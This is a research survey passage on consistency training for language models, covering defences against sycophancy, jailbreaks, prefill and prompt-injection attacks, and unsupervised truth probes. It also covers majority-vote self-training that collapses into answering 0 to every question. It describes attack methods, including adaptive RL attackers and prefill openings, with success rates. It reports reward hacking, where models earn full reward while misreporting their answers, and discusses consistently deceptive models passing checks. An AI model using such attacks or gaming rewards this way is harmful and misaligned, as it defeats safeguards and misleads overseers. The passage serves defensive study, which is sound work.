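For jailbreaks, the stale responses came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the previous-generation model, and did much less damage. The model trained on them was somewhat less resistant to attacks than the BCT model, but answered 87.5% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, compared with 73.1% for the BCT model. Irpan and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.0 Flash may not have been outdated enough to cause harm. A developer may therefore lose little capability by reusing good responses from its previous model.

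### Similar behaviour, different internal changes

Since ACT and BCT had such similar effects on sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues wondered whether they were the same method. If training on words also made the activations more similar, BCT should reduce the ACT loss, and ACT might reduce the BCT loss. The researchers tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy. The distance between clean and wrapped activations increased during BCT, and the BCT loss hardly changed during ACT.

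So a model can learn to respond to a wrapped prompt as if the wrapper weren't there, while processing the wrapped and unwrapped prompts more differently than before. Matching answers are therefore no evidence of matching computation. This doesn't necessarily make BCT superficial, because the distance could also grow if the model gets better at noticing a manipulative wrapper and then disregards it.

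The replies also differed in style. When a jailbreak asked Gemini to play a boastful expert, the BCT model dropped the role and refused. The ACT model stayed in character and lectured the user about the dangers without giving any instructions. Irpan and colleagues counted both as refusals, and found that ACT led to more of these evasive replies and to longer explanations.

### Other parts of the network

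*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to other internal targets and kinds of attack. Each transformer layer has two main parts. Attention heads determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it, and a block called the MLP then transforms the result at each token separately. ACT compares the running total after both parts have contributed, while the paper's two new methods compare the parts themselves.

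MLP consistency training (MLPCT) uses the activations inside the MLP block and lowers

1 − (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

where h and h′ are the clean and wrapped activations. This is the cosine distance, which is 0 when the two point in the same direction, whatever their size. The researchers froze the MLP weights and trained only the attention part, so the model had to learn to pass the same information to an unchanged MLP block.

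Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares each head's probability distribution of attention over earlier tokens in the clean and wrapped prompts. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and stays finite even when one distribution gives zero weight to a token and the other does not.

On five open models, the internal methods were far better than BCT at removing the effect of a user's suggestion. The biased reasoning rate fell to about 2% of its original value with AttCT, 4% with ACT and 19% with MLPCT, but only to 78% with BCT. On a broader set of questions about opinions, most of the sycophancy remained with every method. A model with no sycophancy would score 50% on these questions, and the average score fell only from 90% to between 78% and 84%.

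Gautam and colleagues' jailbreak results conflict much more seriously with Irpan and colleagues'. Gautam and colleagues found that BCT barely changed average attack success on ClearHarm, which was 35% before training and 36% after. Both groups tested Gemma 3 27B on this benchmark. BCT cut attack success from 76% to 11% in Irpan and colleagues' study but left it at about 50% in Gautam and colleagues'. Gautam and colleagues had far less training data, with 164 requests left for this model after filtering, and Irpan and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method. Either difference might explain the gap, but nobody has tested which one does.

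AttCT was the only method that clearly helped, lowering the ClearHarm average to 27%, but it raised Qwen3-4B's compliance with these attacks from 6% to 27%. The results for ACT are unusable because the paper lists scores for it in one table and states in another that it was not tested on jailbreaks.

### Where there is nothing to match

A prefill attack writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Sure, here is how to", and the model continues from there. This only works on systems that let users supply the start of a reply. The prompt is identical with and without the attack, and so are its activations, since a token can't depend on text that comes after it. When the researchers trained on prefill attacks, the internal methods therefore had essentially nothing to correct. Before training, prefilling raised compliance with harmful requests by 52 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B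 and 36 points in Gemma 3 27B. After ACT, the increase was 50 points in Llama and 80 in Gemma. A version of BCT brought both increases to zero on 50 test prompts, but it also trained on some ordinary refusals, which may account for part of the improvement.

In long conversations, Gemma models start producing replies that resemble distress when a user keeps rejecting their answers. After 20 rejections in everyday conversations, 62% of Gemma 3 27B's replies scored high for distress. BCT reduced this to zero, while the three internal methods raised it to 85–90%. Gautam and colleagues point out that the clean prompt was only the original question, so most of the conversation had no clean counterpart. BCT doesn't need one because it trains directly on a calm reply.

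Another attack fills the prompt with harmless facts about a person until the model takes on that person's identity. With 32 facts about a notorious figure or a fictional villain, Gemma 2 27B adopted the identity in 93% of tests. After BCT on facts about Hitler alone, it never adopted any of 44 identities. The training included the test questions, so this shows transfer to new people but not to new questions. MLPCT blocked the identities just as well but made the model's answers worse when the facts were about harmless people such as Mozart.

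BCT also helped with a weakness of inoculation prompting, another safety technique. Developers who fine-tune a model on harmful examples add an instruction describing the bad behaviour, so that the model shows the behaviour only when the instruction is present. On one dataset, restoring the instruction after training triggered the behaviour in 29% to 40% of replies. Gautam and colleagues then trained the model to respond the same way with the instruction as without it. Fewer than 200 examples brought the rate close to zero, both for the original instruction and for most paraphrases of it.

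Based on these results, Gautam and colleagues recommend internal methods when a wrapper surrounds a prompt and every token that matters has a clean counterpart, and BCT when the fault develops over a reply or conversation. Their jailbreak results support this advice only weakly, since one internal method helped and another, MLPCT, did not.

Other experiments, all on Gemma 3 27B, tested whether training against one threat helps with another. BCT on jailbreaks reduced the sycophancy measure to 42% of its original value but didn't reduce jailbreaks, which is hard to explain if the model had simply learned to ignore wrappers. MLPCT on sycophancy made prefill attacks less effective and increased the distress scores.

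The most alarming transfer result is probably a mistake. According to the main text, training the model to stay calm raised jailbreak success from 49% to 87% because it learned to keep engaging with the user. But in the appendix, 87% is the share of harmful requests the same model refused, which would be a large improvement. Calm training had a better-documented side effect when biographical facts were added to a question. The model became more resistant to facts placed before the question, but when the same facts came after the question, its average safety score fell from 78 to 48 out of 100.

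### Reasoning models and adaptive attackers

The tests so far used fixed collections of attacks, but a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), Shah, Brinkmann and Angell trained a separate attacker model against each defended model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded the attacker whenever it got a harmful answer.

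The five target models write out long reasoning before they answer. BCT has to train on all of it, which can run to thousands of tokens, but ACT trains only on the end of the prompt. Because the jailbreaks reworded the whole request, the clean and wrapped prompts shared only about six tokens, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's turn. Both methods used about 100 pairs per model, plus 100 harmless instructions to limit side effects.

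The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. For the adaptive attacker, it gives the percentage of harmful requests for which at least one of 40 attempts succeeded.

| Model | Fixed, untrained | Fixed, ACT | Fixed, BCT | Adaptive, untrained | Adaptive, ACT | Adaptive, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12 | 5 | 0 | 94 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63 | 0 | 18 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
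| Qwen3-1.7B | 63 | 2 | 51 | 100 | 14 | 36 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 74 | 11 | 14 | 88 | 33 | 57 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30 | 1 | 0 | 97 | 0 | 15 |

This reverses Irpan and colleagues' ranking, with ACT at least as good as BCT on every model under adaptive attack. The long reasoning is a plausible cause, but the studies also differ in their models, training data and use of harmless examples, which could explain the reversal too. Shah and colleagues measured side effects mainly by MMLU accuracy, which stayed within a few points of the original for both methods. MMLU doesn't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that look harmful, and such refusals were BCT's main weakness on Gemini.

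The same paper applied both methods to prompt injection, where someone hides an instruction in material the model is processing, such as an email it has to summarise. The clean prompt is the same task without the hidden instruction. The fixed tests badly overstated how well the defences worked. After BCT, Qwen3-8B followed only 2.5% of the injected instructions in one fixed test, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on 94% of examples within eight attempts. With ACT, the figures were 0.7% and 59%. On Gemma-4-E4B, both defences looked nearly perfect against fixed attacks, but the adaptive attacker beat them almost every time.

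One model, Phi-4-reasoning, resisted adaptive injections better after BCT than after ACT, but BCT also cut its accuracy on ordinary tasks in one benchmark from 70% to 7%.

Shah and colleagues also tested when the defended models decide to refuse. They gave each model a jailbreak, replaced its reasoning with reasoning from the undefended model that argued for complying, and let it write only the final answer. The BCT models often followed the planted reasoning, while the ACT models still refused. ACT was useless against prefill attacks in the other experiments because those attacks left the prompt unchanged, so ACT had no difference to train on. Shah and colleagues trained on reworded prompts, and their ACT models apparently learned to decide to refuse before the reasoning began.

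That refusal corresponds to a fairly simple change inside the network. Averaging the difference between the ACT model's activations and the original model's at the shared tokens gave one direction per layer. Adding it to the original Qwen3-8B made the model refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the ACT model made that model comply again. Adding it at moderate strengths caused almost no refusals of harmless prompts, but at the highest strength the model refused about 21% of them.

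This leaves unclear whether ACT taught the models to ignore wrappers or just to refuse more readily when one is present. Every wrapped request in the jailbreak training data was harmful, and the harmless examples had no wrappers, so either explanation fits the data. Training on harmless requests inside the same kinds of wrapper would distinguish these explanations, because a model that ignores the wrapper should still answer those requests.

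## Does being consistent make answers correct?

Correct answers satisfy every valid consistency relation, but so do many sets of wrong answers. Take three statements about Australia, which has one capital city:

- S: Canberra is the capital.
- N: Canberra is not the capital.
- M: Sydney is not the capital.

A model can label these true or false in eight ways. N is the negation of S, so exactly one of the two must be true, which rules out four of the eight. S implies M, which rules out one more, where S is true and M is false. Three assignments pass both checks:

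| S | N | M | What the labels amount to |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | True | Canberra is the capital |
| False | True | True | Some third city is the capital |
| False | True | False | Sydney is the capital |

Only the first is correct, and neither relation gives any reason to prefer it.

With more questions, the relations rule out a larger share of the possible sets of answers, but the remaining sets are no more accurate on average. Ten unrelated yes-or-no questions, each paired with its negation, allow 2²⁰ sets of answers, or about a million. Requiring opposite answers to each question and its negation leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets and rules out 99.9%. The remaining sets still get five of the ten questions right on average, the same as flipping a coin. They include the set that gets every question wrong, because reversing all the answers in a consistent set produces another consistent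 set.

Something other than the relations therefore has to pick out the correct set. BCT uses the model's answer to the clean prompt, right or wrong. Other researchers have hoped to reach the truth itself, reasoning that a model trained on vast amounts of text already represents which statements are true, and that consistency can help find or strengthen that representation.

### Searching the activations for truth

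*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which leaves the language model unchanged and trains a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. Consistency is the probe's only training signal, so CCS is a good test of what that signal can reveal.

For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", CCS works like this:

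1. The researchers write the question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the model's activations on each.
2. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" example, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could just learn which word came last.
3. The probe converts the two activations into p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true. Training lowers the average over all questions of

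L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 meets this condition, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. That probe then has a loss of 0.25, while one that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

Burns and colleagues hoped that few features of a language model other than truth would satisfy both terms. Across ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the CCS probe on the same model stayed above 82%.

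The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", which is the mirror-image problem again. The researchers scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, though they also describe a way to settle the direction without labels. A bigger problem for the theory is that a simpler method did almost as well without the consistency loss. It used the direction along which the difference between paired activations varied most across questions, and reached 70.1% accuracy.

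### Why other features pass the same test

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that a probe can reach zero CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, let h(q) be 1 if question q contains the letter z and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q) answers "Yes" exactly when the question contains a z. Its two probabilities sum to one and the smaller is always zero, so its loss is zero.

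Their second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any set of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers with exactly the same loss. It replaces p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ wherever the original probe disagrees with the chosen answers. This holds at least for a corrected version of the loss that treats high and low probabilities alike.

These proofs show that such probes exist, but they don't show that training finds them. A linear probe can't compute every property of a question, and truth might be the easiest for it to detect. So Farquhar and colleagues added other features to the prompts and checked what the probes learned.

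In the first experiment, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers randomly ended half the prompts with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". The probe's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. In many of the 50 training runs, it separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

Real prompts don't end in "Banana", but they do contain opinions. In the second experiment, each prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her verdict on the review, again at random. The probes learned Alice's verdict and ignored the review. (A model trained to follow instructions showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.)

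In the third experiment, the prompt showed Alice answering questions about the topics of example texts. She always answered wrongly when a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt left out her answer for the final text. When that text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes still predicted the wrong answer she would have given, though they did well on other topics. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate here.

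A probe trained on labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the correct answers. It is less clear what the unsupervised probes had found. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the second experiment might detect only whether two words in the prompt match, rather than Alice's opinion. In either case, it had not found the sentiment of the review.

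Burns and colleagues list adding more relations among possible improvements, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and those beliefs would satisfy the extra relations too. This is a conjecture about future methods, but the three statements about Australia show why it's hard to dismiss. Someone who thinks Sydney is the capital can also deny that Canberra is, without contradiction.

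### Letting the model's confidence decide

In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) used the model's own confidence to choose among consistent answers. In the unsupervised version of deductive closure training (DCT), the model writes factual claims, then statements that follow from each claim and statements that contradict it. It separately estimates how likely each statement is to be true. A search then finds the most probable set of true-or-false labels that respects the implications and contradictions, and the model trains on the result.

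Suppose the model writes "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and gives it a probability of 0.6. It gives 0.3 to an implication, "Australia's capital is on the coast", and 0.7 to a contradiction, "Canberra is the capital of Australia". Accepting the Sydney claim means also accepting the coast claim and rejecting the Canberra claim, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.054. Accepting only the Canberra claim has a higher probability, 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.196, so the search chooses it and corrects the mistake.

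But if the model had given the Sydney claim a probability of 0.9, keeping the claim would have scored 0.081 and rejecting it 0.049. DCT would then have trained the model to treat Sydney, not Canberra, as the capital. DCT corrects an error only when the related statements outweigh it, and otherwise spreads it.

In the experiments, resolving contradictions usually favoured the correct answer. Llama-2-7B, a small open model, judged claims from a fact-checking benchmark called CREAK with 71.7% accuracy before training and 83.5% after unsupervised DCT. Without the consistency search, the same procedure reached 77.5%. However, training only on the model's original claims, without implications or contradictions, reached 80.0%, and the full method's advantage over this was not statistically significant. Much of the gain may therefore come from training on claims the model already judged well.

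Akyürek and colleagues also tested 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false. After training, the share of pairs in which the model called both claims true fell from 34.4% to 19.2%, and the share in which it judged both correctly rose from 36.8% to 49.6%. Some of this change came from the model calling more claims false. The published figures imply that pairs with both claims labelled false rose from about 18% to 28%.

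DCT helped more when people supplied the starting facts. In one test, a model was trained on ten new facts and asked questions that depended on combining them with other knowledge. It answered 0.7% of the questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning on the facts, and 41.7% after the best version of DCT. With 1,000 new facts, the figures were 4.1% and 15.4%. In another test, models learned statements such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence" and then had to name Karen Lawrence's child. Accuracy on these reversed questions rose from 2.2% to 48.3%.

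The first of these tests used new facts that were deliberately false. One linked the American basketball player Chauncey Billups to pesäpallo, a Finnish form of baseball, and the model inferred that he was born in Finland. An answer counted as correct if it followed from the invented fact, so the experiment shows that the method can spread a falsehood through a model's other answers. Akyürek and colleagues warn that someone could use the method to make misinformation more coherent.

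### Labels that predict one another

The most impressive results for coherence come from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025). In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, they had a pretrained model label a whole dataset without seeing any correct labels, using a method called internal coherence maximisation (ICM). A pretrained model has learned to predict text but has had no further training to act as an assistant. ICM looks for the labels that maximise

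U = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I

Here yᵢ is the label for example xᵢ, I is the number of contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum measures mutual predictability, or how well the model predicts each label from all the others. It is high when the labels follow a single idea that the model recognises, such as whether a piece of mathematics is correct.

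The search begins with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labelled examples, and resolves any contradictions this creates. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls, it sometimes still keeps the change, but less often as the search goes on. The contradiction rules are simple: two different answers to a question can't both be true, and two responses can't each be better than the other.

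Mutual predictability also helps with the mirror-image problem. If the task is to judge which of two actions is more harmless, swapping every "True" and "False" would leave the number of contradictions unchanged. But the model has already learned something about what "harmless" means, so it assigns a higher probability to "honesty is more harmless than lying" than to the reverse.

The table compares the percentage of correct answers from models fine-tuned on ICM's labels, models fine-tuned on labels from people or from the benchmark, and CCS.

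| Task | CCS | ICM labels | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Picking the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Guessing the gender of a blog's author | not tested | 79.7 | 80.5 |

Each label supplied with Alpaca came from a single crowdworker, and crowdworkers make mistakes. On the gender task, people scored only about 60%, so ICM recovered an ability that people could not have taught by labelling examples. Wen and colleagues found these results suspiciously good, so they removed the true labels from their data files and ran the search again. A co-author also replicated the findings with separate code on a different model. The team could not rule out that Llama had seen the public benchmarks in pretraining, but they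 think this is unlikely to explain all of the results.

They also labelled 5,000 comparisons with a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet, Anthropic's model, and used them to train a reward model, which scores responses during reinforcement learning. On average, the resulting assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. Another Anthropic reward model judged the responses, so the result is more direct evidence of agreement with that model than of quality.

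Wen and colleagues then designed a task that ICM could not solve. They decided that a poem mentioning the sun was always better than one that didn't, and asked the model to label which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance. The intended labels were perfectly consistent, but nothing the model had learned about good poems favored ones that mention the sun.

Without the contradiction rules, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, but on Alpaca the search almost always ended up giving every example the same label, much like the model that answers "B" to everything. The rules therefore prevent this collapse, but Wen and colleagues credit mutual predictability with most of the method's success.

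### The case for training on consistency anyway

Pres and colleagues accept that consistency can't replace other training signals, but argue that developers should optimise for it alongside them. They criticise pointwise training because it scores each response separately and so can miss faults such as sycophancy. With enough varied data, pointwise training might produce a consistent model anyway, but Pres and colleagues think developers have nearly run out of public text, and the faults remain.

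Their simplest proposal is to maximise

L(θ) + λC(θ)

where L is an ordinary pointwise objective, C is the average consistency score and λ sets its weight. They include L "to prevent trivial solutions". Alternatively, a developer could consider only models that satisfy the relation, or find the consistent set of answers closest to the model's current ones and train towards it. They describe DCT as roughly one round of the last method.

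L can reward either correct answers or staying close to the original model, and the choice greatly affects whether the trained model's answers are true. Rewarding correct answers brings in outside information. Staying close to the original model prevents collapse, but preserves its mistakes along with its knowledge. In one of their examples, Pres and colleagues want a model's stated confidence to match how often it is right, but they note that the model can't compute this without the correct answers, which have to come from outside.

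They respond to several objections:

- *Training may settle on useless answers.* A model can avoid contradicting itself by being excessively cautious. They recommend training for helpfulness at the same time, or limiting how far the model can move from its original behaviour.
- *Consistency may cost ability.* They agree that it could make a model too rigid where context should matter, and leave the size of this cost to experiment. They think some loss of accuracy would be worthwhile for a model that could reliably explain itself.
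- *Hand-designed structure usually loses to scale.* Researchers have often built symmetries into a network's architecture, only for larger general-purpose networks to overtake them. Pres and colleagues reply that their constraints apply to behaviour and leave the architecture alone.
- *A consistent model could be consistently deceptive.* Strong pressure for consistency might encourage a model to form a stable picture of itself, including when it is being tested. They reply that deception should be harder to sustain across many related checks, and that a model trained to describe itself faithfully might simply report its intentions.

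The first two replies are sensible, and the collapse of ICM on Alpaca supports the first. The reply about deception is much weaker because it depends on the checks exposing a deceptive policy. A policy of appearing honest could pass them for the same reason that Alice's opinions satisfied the CCS loss. Pres and colleagues concede that consistent behaviour doesn't guarantee honesty, and they want developers to target particular inconsistencies that cause known problems rather than aim for perfect consistency.

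### What the model must already know

Consistency can help only if the model has something correct to be consistent with. According to Burns and colleagues, CCS requires that the model can judge whether a statement is true, and that it does so when it reads the statement. The first requirement may explain why, on TruthfulQA, ICM did worse than training on correct labels with an 8-billion-parameter Llama but matched it with the 70-billion-parameter version.

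Truth also has to stand out from other patterns in the data. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies this as an implicit assumption of CCS. Once researchers remove the difference between "Yes" and "No", knowledge has to be the most prominent difference left. The "Banana" and "Shed" examples violate that assumption, and the sun poems violate the equivalent assumption for ICM.

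Finally, the model's correct answers have to support one another strongly enough to outweigh its errors. Akyürek and colleagues give a precise condition for a simplified DCT without the consistency search. Suppose the model's starting answers are correct with probability at least p\*, and seeing a correct one makes the right answer to a related question at least 1/p\* times as likely on average. Then training can't make that right answer less likely. If 80% of the starting answers are correct, seeing a correct one has to raise the chance of a right answer by a factor of 1.25, for example from 60% to 75%. If only half are correct, it has to double the chance, which is impossible if the model already gets the related question right more than half the time.

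*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a more general explanation. It treats the pretrained model as a prior, a starting judgement about which sets of answers are plausible, and coherence as a way to find the most plausible set. The search uses no labels, but the full process is semi-supervised because the model learned its prior from data. Consistency regularisation similarly spreads a few labels across many examples, but in coherence optimisation the information comes from pretraining.

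ICM's robustness to bad starting labels fits this account. When all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, because the model's prior gradually corrected them. But a prior can also favour mistakes. Wen and colleagues found that ICM's labels worked better in the model's prompt than equally accurate labels with random errors. They suspect this is because ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task. If so, the remaining errors are ones the model rates as likely, and checking its answers against one another is unlikely to reveal them.

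## What happens when agreement itself is the reward?

ICM searches for one coherent set of labels and then trains the model on it. Majority-vote training skips the search. It samples many answers to each question from the model and uses the most common one as the training label. The updated model then produces the next labels.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call their version test-time reinforcement learning, because it trains a model on the questions of a test without revealing the answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, developed nearly the same method at about the same time and used it mainly on ordinary training questions. One round works like this:

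1. The model writes many responses to a question, each with its own reasoning. Zuo and colleagues sampled 64.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the label.
3. Each response gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. This is the majority-vote reward.
4. Training compares each reward with the average for that question, then makes responses above the average more likely and responses below it less likely.
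5. The updated model answers the next batch of questions, and the process repeats.

The comparison in the fourth step is the advantage:

A(y) = r(y) − r̄

Here r(y) is the reward for response y and r̄ is the average reward for the question. If 55 of 100 responses match the label, r̄ is 0.55, so a matching response has an advantage of 0.45 and any other has −0.55. If all 100 match, every advantage is zero and the question has no further effect on training, whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

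### The same update on two questions

Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 55% of its samples and spreads the rest over various wrong answers. On a second question, 40% of its samples give the same wrong answer and 35% give the right one. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the most common answer always wins the vote and that each round of training multiplies the winning answer's odds by 1.5. After one round, the odds of the wrong answer to the second question rise from 40 to 60 to 60 to 60, so its share grows from 40% to 50%. The shares of the other answers shrink in proportion.

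| Round | Question 1: right answer, leading (%) | Question 2: wrong answer, leading (%) | Question 2: right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55 | 40 | 35 |
| 1 | 65 | 50 | 29 |
| 2 | 73 | 60 | 23 |
| 3 | 80 | 69 | 18 |
| 10 | 99 | 97 | 1 |

The same training makes the model's answers to the first question almost perfect and ruins its answers to the second, yet the reward approaches its maximum on both.

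*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the vote discards a lot of information. On the second question, the right answer gets zero reward, the same as an answer that appeared only once, even though a 40–35 split is a good reason to doubt the winner. The paper adds that the right answer is often not the most common one on difficult reasoning problems.

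Average accuracy on these two questions still rises from 45% to 50%, so a test score can rise even as the model becomes almost certain to get some questions wrong. The average can't go above 50% because the original majority answer is right on only one of the two questions.

### Early gains

The published gains are large, especially for models that can already do some mathematics. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on AIME 2024, a 30-question competition for strong school students. Its accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, or about eight more right answers. On MATH-500, a larger and easier set, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, but on graduate-level science questions it fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. On AIME, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4.6% to 10.0%, while Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero.

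Training on one test also improved Qwen's scores on the others, so the model hadn't just memorised its own answers. It also became more accurate than the majority vote of its answers before training, which the two-question example can't explain.

The test-time method can apparently do almost as well as training on the same questions with the answers supplied, but it doesn't always. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B averaged 51.6% on three mathematics tests after majority-vote training and 78.7% after training with the answers. Some of that gap may come from the model memorising the supplied answers. Gains on Qwen models also call for some caution, because other researchers have found that random or incorrect rewards sometimes improve a model as much as correct ones do.

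Shafayat and colleagues used majority-vote training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with three sets of mathematics problems, then measured its accuracy on three other tests. With two of the training sets, majority-vote training did about as well as training with an answer key, and accuracy roughly doubled.

The third set, DAPO, had 17,398 problems, mostly from a competition training site. At first, accuracy rose as fast as it did with an answer key. It peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about 75% of the final score reached with the answer key, and then fell sharply. With the answer key, the model kept improving slowly past that point. Accuracy also collapsed on one of the other sets when the researchers went through it more than twice.

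### Answering 0 to everything

The majority-vote reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues read the model's responses from after the collapse and found nearly random text, followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question. The model earned full reward because its final answers matched each other, as they would for a model that answers "B" to every exam question.

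*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. Its scores improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps. The paper includes two responses from step 846. In one, the model correctly calculated that a sugar solution required 68.4 grams of sucrose. In the other, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. In both cases it then gave 0 as its final answer. Every other sample also answered 0, so both responses earned the full reward.

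So the model could still solve these problems. It had only stopped reporting the solution, which the reward didn't require. Training would have looked perfect to a researcher who watched only the reward.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, had warned about almost exactly this ten months earlier, with the example of a model that outputs 0 for every mathematics problem. They also give a proposition that, under a majority-vote reward, the probability of a question's most common answer tends to 1, whether or not it's correct. This happens to both questions in the table. The proposition doesn't imply that every question ends up with the *same* answer, because a model would also earn full reward by giving different answers to different questions, as long as it answered each question the same way every time. But a single answer for everything is much simpler to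 learn, and Shafayat and colleagues expect training to produce it when it's easier than solving the problems.

Agreement can also rise faster than accuracy without a total collapse. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 and tracked the share of samples that gave the majority answer. This share rose much faster than in training with correct answers and soon reached its limit, while accuracy levelled off at around step 125. They conclude that the model had come to favour consistent wrong answers. Their measurements do show agreement rising without a matching gain in accuracy, but accuracy did not fall, so this is much milder than what happened to Qwen2.5-3B.

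In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, only the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved and stayed stable when the reward came from majority votes. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its reward went up.

### How wrong votes can still help

In the two-question example, the votes on each question affect only the answers to that question. A real model uses the same weights for every question, and Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that this makes wrong votes much less harmful than they look.

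After test-time training on MATH-500, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. Some majority answers that had been wrong must have become right, which means that the model used what it learned on some questions to answer others.

Each training step adds up the weight changes from a whole batch of questions. The changes from correct labels point partly in the same direction, so their shared part grows in proportion to the number of questions. If the errors from wrong labels point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their total grows only with the square root of that number. Suppose each question contributes one unit of useful change and one unit of error. With 100 questions, the useful change adds up to 100 units and the error to about 10. With 10,000 questions, the useful change adds up to 10,000 units and the error to about 100.

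Wilson and colleagues checked whether the errors are unrelated. For five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, they used the same responses to calculate one update from majority votes and another from correct answers. After they corrected for noise from the limited number of questions, the two updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 of the questions they could compare. They estimated that the combined update still made correct responses more likely on 82% of those questions. At ordinary batch sizes, a question's own votes caused less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it.

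The researchers then corrupted some of the correct rewards to see which kinds of error do damage. The cosine between two updates is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they conflict. The cosine stayed at about 1 when the researchers flipped 20% of the rewards at random. It fell to 0.29 when they flipped the same share by a fixed rule based on response length, and to −0.13 when they flipped 31% that way. A few errors that all push the update in the same direction can do more harm than many random ones.

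Wilson and colleagues compared single updates, so their comparison doesn't show that two whole training runs end in the same place. Over 20 steps, majority-vote training raised the model's majority accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with correct answers raised it to 84.5%. The errors also accumulated slightly faster from step to step than unrelated errors would.

These runs lasted 26 steps on one model, while the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw came after several hundred. So the paper explains the early gains well but does not settle what causes the later collapse. Its reasoning suggests that cancellation would eventually fail because a growing habit of answering 0 pushes the weights in the same direction on every question. Wilson and colleagues expect failures where a model has the same misconception on many questions, or where training repeats the same questions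 until the errors build up, and test-time training on a small test does repeat its questions.

### When an answer locks in

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied when a question's outcome becomes fixed. They count a question as locked in when one answer reaches a probability of 95%. They kept training on some sets of questions for 300 steps, and no other answer overtook the winner in any of the 1,792 locked-in questions.

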